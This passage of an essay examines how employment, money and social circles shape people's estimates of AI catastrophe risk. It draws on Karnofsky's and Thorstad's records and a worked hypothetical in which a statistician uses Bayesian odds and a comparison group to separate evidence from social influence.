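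Some of the people whom 80,000 Hours consulted warned that colleagues could change a new employee's mind "not for reasons you would endorse". High pay is another influence. According to Transformer, the average stipend of a computer science doctoral student is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Compensation also usually includes a financial stake in the company and rewards people for staying, at least in the first few years. Some employees call this arrangement "golden handcuffs" and stay longer than they think they should.

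Companies can also affect what outsiders hear. Until a public outcry in May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or even mention the agreements. Former employees' silence before then was poor evidence that they had no complaints. A former OpenAI researcher told the publication Transformer that the company demanded much less support for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If so, a newcomer who relies on the company's papers is like Marta, whose hosts chose which fields to show her.

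80,000 Hours advises employees of AI companies to keep friends outside the company and stay in close contact with people who are trying to reduce AI risk. This is sensible, but it mainly guards against becoming complacent. Suppose an employee was recruited into the concerned camp as a student, and her new colleagues are giving her good reasons to worry less. By following the advice, she would return to the people who recruited her. She also needs contact with well-informed people who belong to neither side. 80,000 Hours has a stake in the matter, since it campaigns to reduce AI risk and Coefficient Giving is its largest funder.

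Some people join an AI company hoping to make it more careful. A commenter on the forum post *Selling out to AI companies is bad* suspects that almost everyone expects to influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everybody. None of these people measured how far anyone's estimate of AI risk moved. A company could measure this by asking recruits for their estimates before their first day and again a year later, and asking the same of people who turned down its offers.

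### What Karnofsky's record shows

Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, left an unusually full record of moving closer to the concerned camp. In 2012, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend donations to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Karnofsky had three objections to the Institute's arguments. First, the Institute hoped to design a very powerful AI whose goals would match human values, and he thought such an AI would have more than a 90% chance of causing disaster even if a hundred experts had checked the design. Second, he thought the Institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps displays a route and leaves the user to decide, whereas an agent carries out its own plan. Third, he thought the Institute's scenario depended on a sudden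 jump to superhuman intelligence that it had not argued for. He also complained that few impressive people endorsed the Institute, and that someone had stolen $118,803 from it in a year when its budget was $541,080.

Karnofsky also said what might change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply, and said better endorsements or achievements could make a difference. His statement resembles the record Marta could have kept before going to the farm, except that he gave no probabilities.

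Holden Karnofsky announced that he had changed his mind about AI risk in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), and explained why at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that AI experts ignored the Singularity Institute because they had strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people in the field and got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested or afraid of appearing unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss the risk.

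Then *Superintelligence* came out. Karnofsky thought its message was much like the Institute's, and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it drew considerable praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and saw no AI researcher make his argument about tools. He also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

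The book's reception was evidence that experts were not holding back strong objections, because such objections would probably have come out in response to it. Suppose Karnofsky had been 70% confident that experts were holding back a strong objection, and thought a famous book had an 80% chance of drawing it out. When none appeared, his confidence should have fallen to 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3), or about 32%. This would have removed a reason to dismiss the risk without showing that the risk was large.

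The calculation also assumes that Karnofsky was right to find the criticisms weak. By 2016 he was sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who had much stronger ties to effective altruists than he did. Karnofsky considered whether his changing social circle had influenced him and called it a "relatively minor" factor. He may be right, but people are poor at judging by introspection what has influenced them, as Maier's experiment with the swinging cords showed. A knowledgeable reader with no friends in either camp could have checked his judgment of the criticisms.

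Earlier documents show that he changed less than the story suggests. He had already written in the 2010 blog post that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" that deserved serious discussion, and in 2012 he called reducing extinction risks a promising cause for donors. He had probably never belonged to the sceptical camp. He mainly changed his mind about the Institute and its supporters, and about whether the problem deserved money.

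The concerned camp also responded patiently to one critic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute in 2012, read a draft of Karnofsky's attack and replied that its complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not clearly answered. But Karnofsky could influence where donations went, and a student with the same objections might have been treated less patiently. Karnofsky's ties to the field have since grown. A note by 80,000 Hours discloses that he is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who owns equity in Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties are a stronger reason for caution about his later writing on AI companies than about his 2016 essay.

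### Staying sceptical, and leaving

The philosopher David Thorstad spent years among longtermists without adopting their conclusions. He was a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where many colleagues took longtermism seriously, and he has since criticised the movement in papers and on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect AI to improve itself at an accelerating rate for long. One of its arguments is that improvements tend to become harder to find.

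Thorstad's case shows that someone can know the concerned camp's arguments and people well and still disagree, but not how often this happens. Philosophers earn recognition for original objections, so he had a professional reason to remain a critic, just as Harding's credibility among anthropologists depended on not being born again. Anyone can check his published arguments, but checking them doesn't show whether he would have changed his mind if they had failed.

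Someone who had left the concerned camp could say more about the social consequences of doubt. Three researchers who quit one forecasting organisation for an AI startup are a near example, although they may never have been very worried about AI. In *casebash's shortform*, a series of forum posts, casebash responded that such organisations should hire more carefully. casebash wanted them to employ people with varied views, but only if the less worried ones didn't use what they learned to make money by speeding AI up.

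casebash was objecting to what the three did, and didn't say they should have kept their doubts to themselves. But an organisation that followed the advice clumsily would stop hiring sceptics and lose the people most likely to correct it. The founders' reasons are also hard to interpret. Someone who starts an AI company profits from believing that AI is fairly safe, and unless she recorded her estimate beforehand, nobody can tell whether the belief or the business plan came first.

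### A newcomer who starts at 5%

In a hypothetical case, a statistician named Ruth thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe this century. She wants to understand two statements that appeared on 10 November 2026.

The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, also predicts that AI will keep improving quickly, but its authors think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They see a growing gap between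 AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

Much of the disagreement is about the speed of AI progress, so Ruth first works out how much speed affects her estimate. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 12% if AI can replace the best researchers by the end of 2027, and at 4% if it can't. She thinks there is a one-in-eight chance that it can, so her overall estimate is 0.125 × 12% + 0.875 × 4% = 5%. If the AI Futures Project persuaded her to raise that chance to one in two, her estimate would be 8%. Even if she became certain of the 2027 date, her estimate would only reach 12%, so to go higher she would also have to change her mind about what such an AI would do.

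She then spends three months with a concerned research group and three with a university group whose members think catastrophe very unlikely. With each group, she works the same hours, shares meals, and reads both statements. Every Friday she writes down her estimate and whatever changed it.

Ruth also recruits 30 people with similar jobs and estimates near 5%, who follow the news but join neither group. She needs this comparison because AI changed so quickly in 2026 that her estimate might have moved a lot even if she had stayed at home. Before the November update, even the AI Futures author with the shortest forecast gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029.

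| When | Ruth | Median of the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 5% |
| After three months with the concerned group | 20% | 8% |
| After three months with the sceptical group | 12% | 9% |
| Three months after leaving | 10% | 9% |

Evidence multiplies odds, so she makes the comparison in odds. During her first stay, her odds rose from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75, while the comparison group's rose by a factor of 1.65. Dividing her factor by the group's leaves a factor of about 2.9 that the news doesn't explain. During her second stay, her odds fell to 0.55 times their earlier value while the comparison group's rose by a factor of 1.14, which leaves a factor of about 0.48.

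Each group roughly undid the other's effect. She uses her notes to estimate how much of each shift came from learning. With the concerned group, she had watched a safety test that the comparison group knew nothing about, and she gave it a likelihood ratio of 1.5. She had also come across an argument about AI systems' goals that she couldn't fault after a week of trying, and she gave it 1.3. Together these account for a factor of 1.95 out of the 2.9, leaving a factor of about 1.5 unexplained.

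Her Friday estimates suggest where the rest came from. Her estimate rose from 13% to 18% in the two weeks after the group's director hinted at a job, although she had written down no new evidence. This multiplied her odds by about 1.5.

With the sceptical group she learned how slowly hospitals had adopted a program that already worked well, and she gave this evidence a ratio of 0.7. A colleague there also showed her a flaw in the safety test, which she gave a ratio of 0.8. The product of the two is 0.56, which accounts for most of the fall. If she starts from the comparison group's 9% and applies only the evidence in her notes, she gets just under 10%, so her notes don't support 2 of her 12 percentage points.

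Ruth could easily bias this test without meaning to. If she had given the safety test a ratio of 1.9 instead of 1.5, her notes would have supported 12%. She should write down each ratio on the day she sees the evidence, and ask someone who doesn't know her estimate to judge the same evidence. The comparison with her 30 people is also rough. If people like her had really moved to 6% after three months, the concerned group's effect would have been a factor of 3.9, but if they had moved to 11%, it would have been only 2.0. Her 30 people may also have been less curious about AI than she was, and repetition in the news may have swayed some of them.

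To test her reasons on outsiders, the newcomer explains the AI Futures Project's argument to the university group and Kapoor and colleagues' argument to the concerned group, without either side's jargon. She then asks people who hold each view whether she has explained it correctly. At lunch with each group, she raises the other side's best point and notes whether people argue with it or laugh at it.

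Next she needs a forecast on which the two statements differ. She gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to replace the best researchers by the end of 2027 if the AI Futures Project is broadly right, and 10% if Kapoor and colleagues are. Both figures are her own readings, since neither team gave them. If AI has that ability by then, she should multiply the odds in favour of the AI Futures Project's view by 6. If it doesn't, she should multiply them by 40/90, or about 0.44.

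Each side could excuse a failed prediction, so she should set the terms of the test in advance. The AI Futures Project reasonably says its forecast doesn't apply if there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, but she has to write down what would count as one. Defenders of Kapoor and colleagues could reclassify any task that AI masters as "checkable", so she lists the open-ended tasks beforehand. Even a clear success for the AI Futures Project would settle only the question of speed. On her original figures, it would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 12%.

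Three months after leaving both groups, Ruth estimates the risk at 10% from memory, and again at 10% after rereading her notes. The percentage points she had no argument for seem to have disappeared once she stopped spending time with the groups. She still can't tell whether the order of her visits mattered, because she visited the sceptics last. Testing that would require several newcomers to make the same visits in randomly assigned orders.

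Her starting point affects the result more than any of these corrections does. Together, the news and the evidence in her notes roughly doubled her odds. The same change would have moved someone who began at 0.1%, like the median sceptic in the forecasting project, to 0.2%, and someone who began at 25%, like the median concerned participant, to about 41%.
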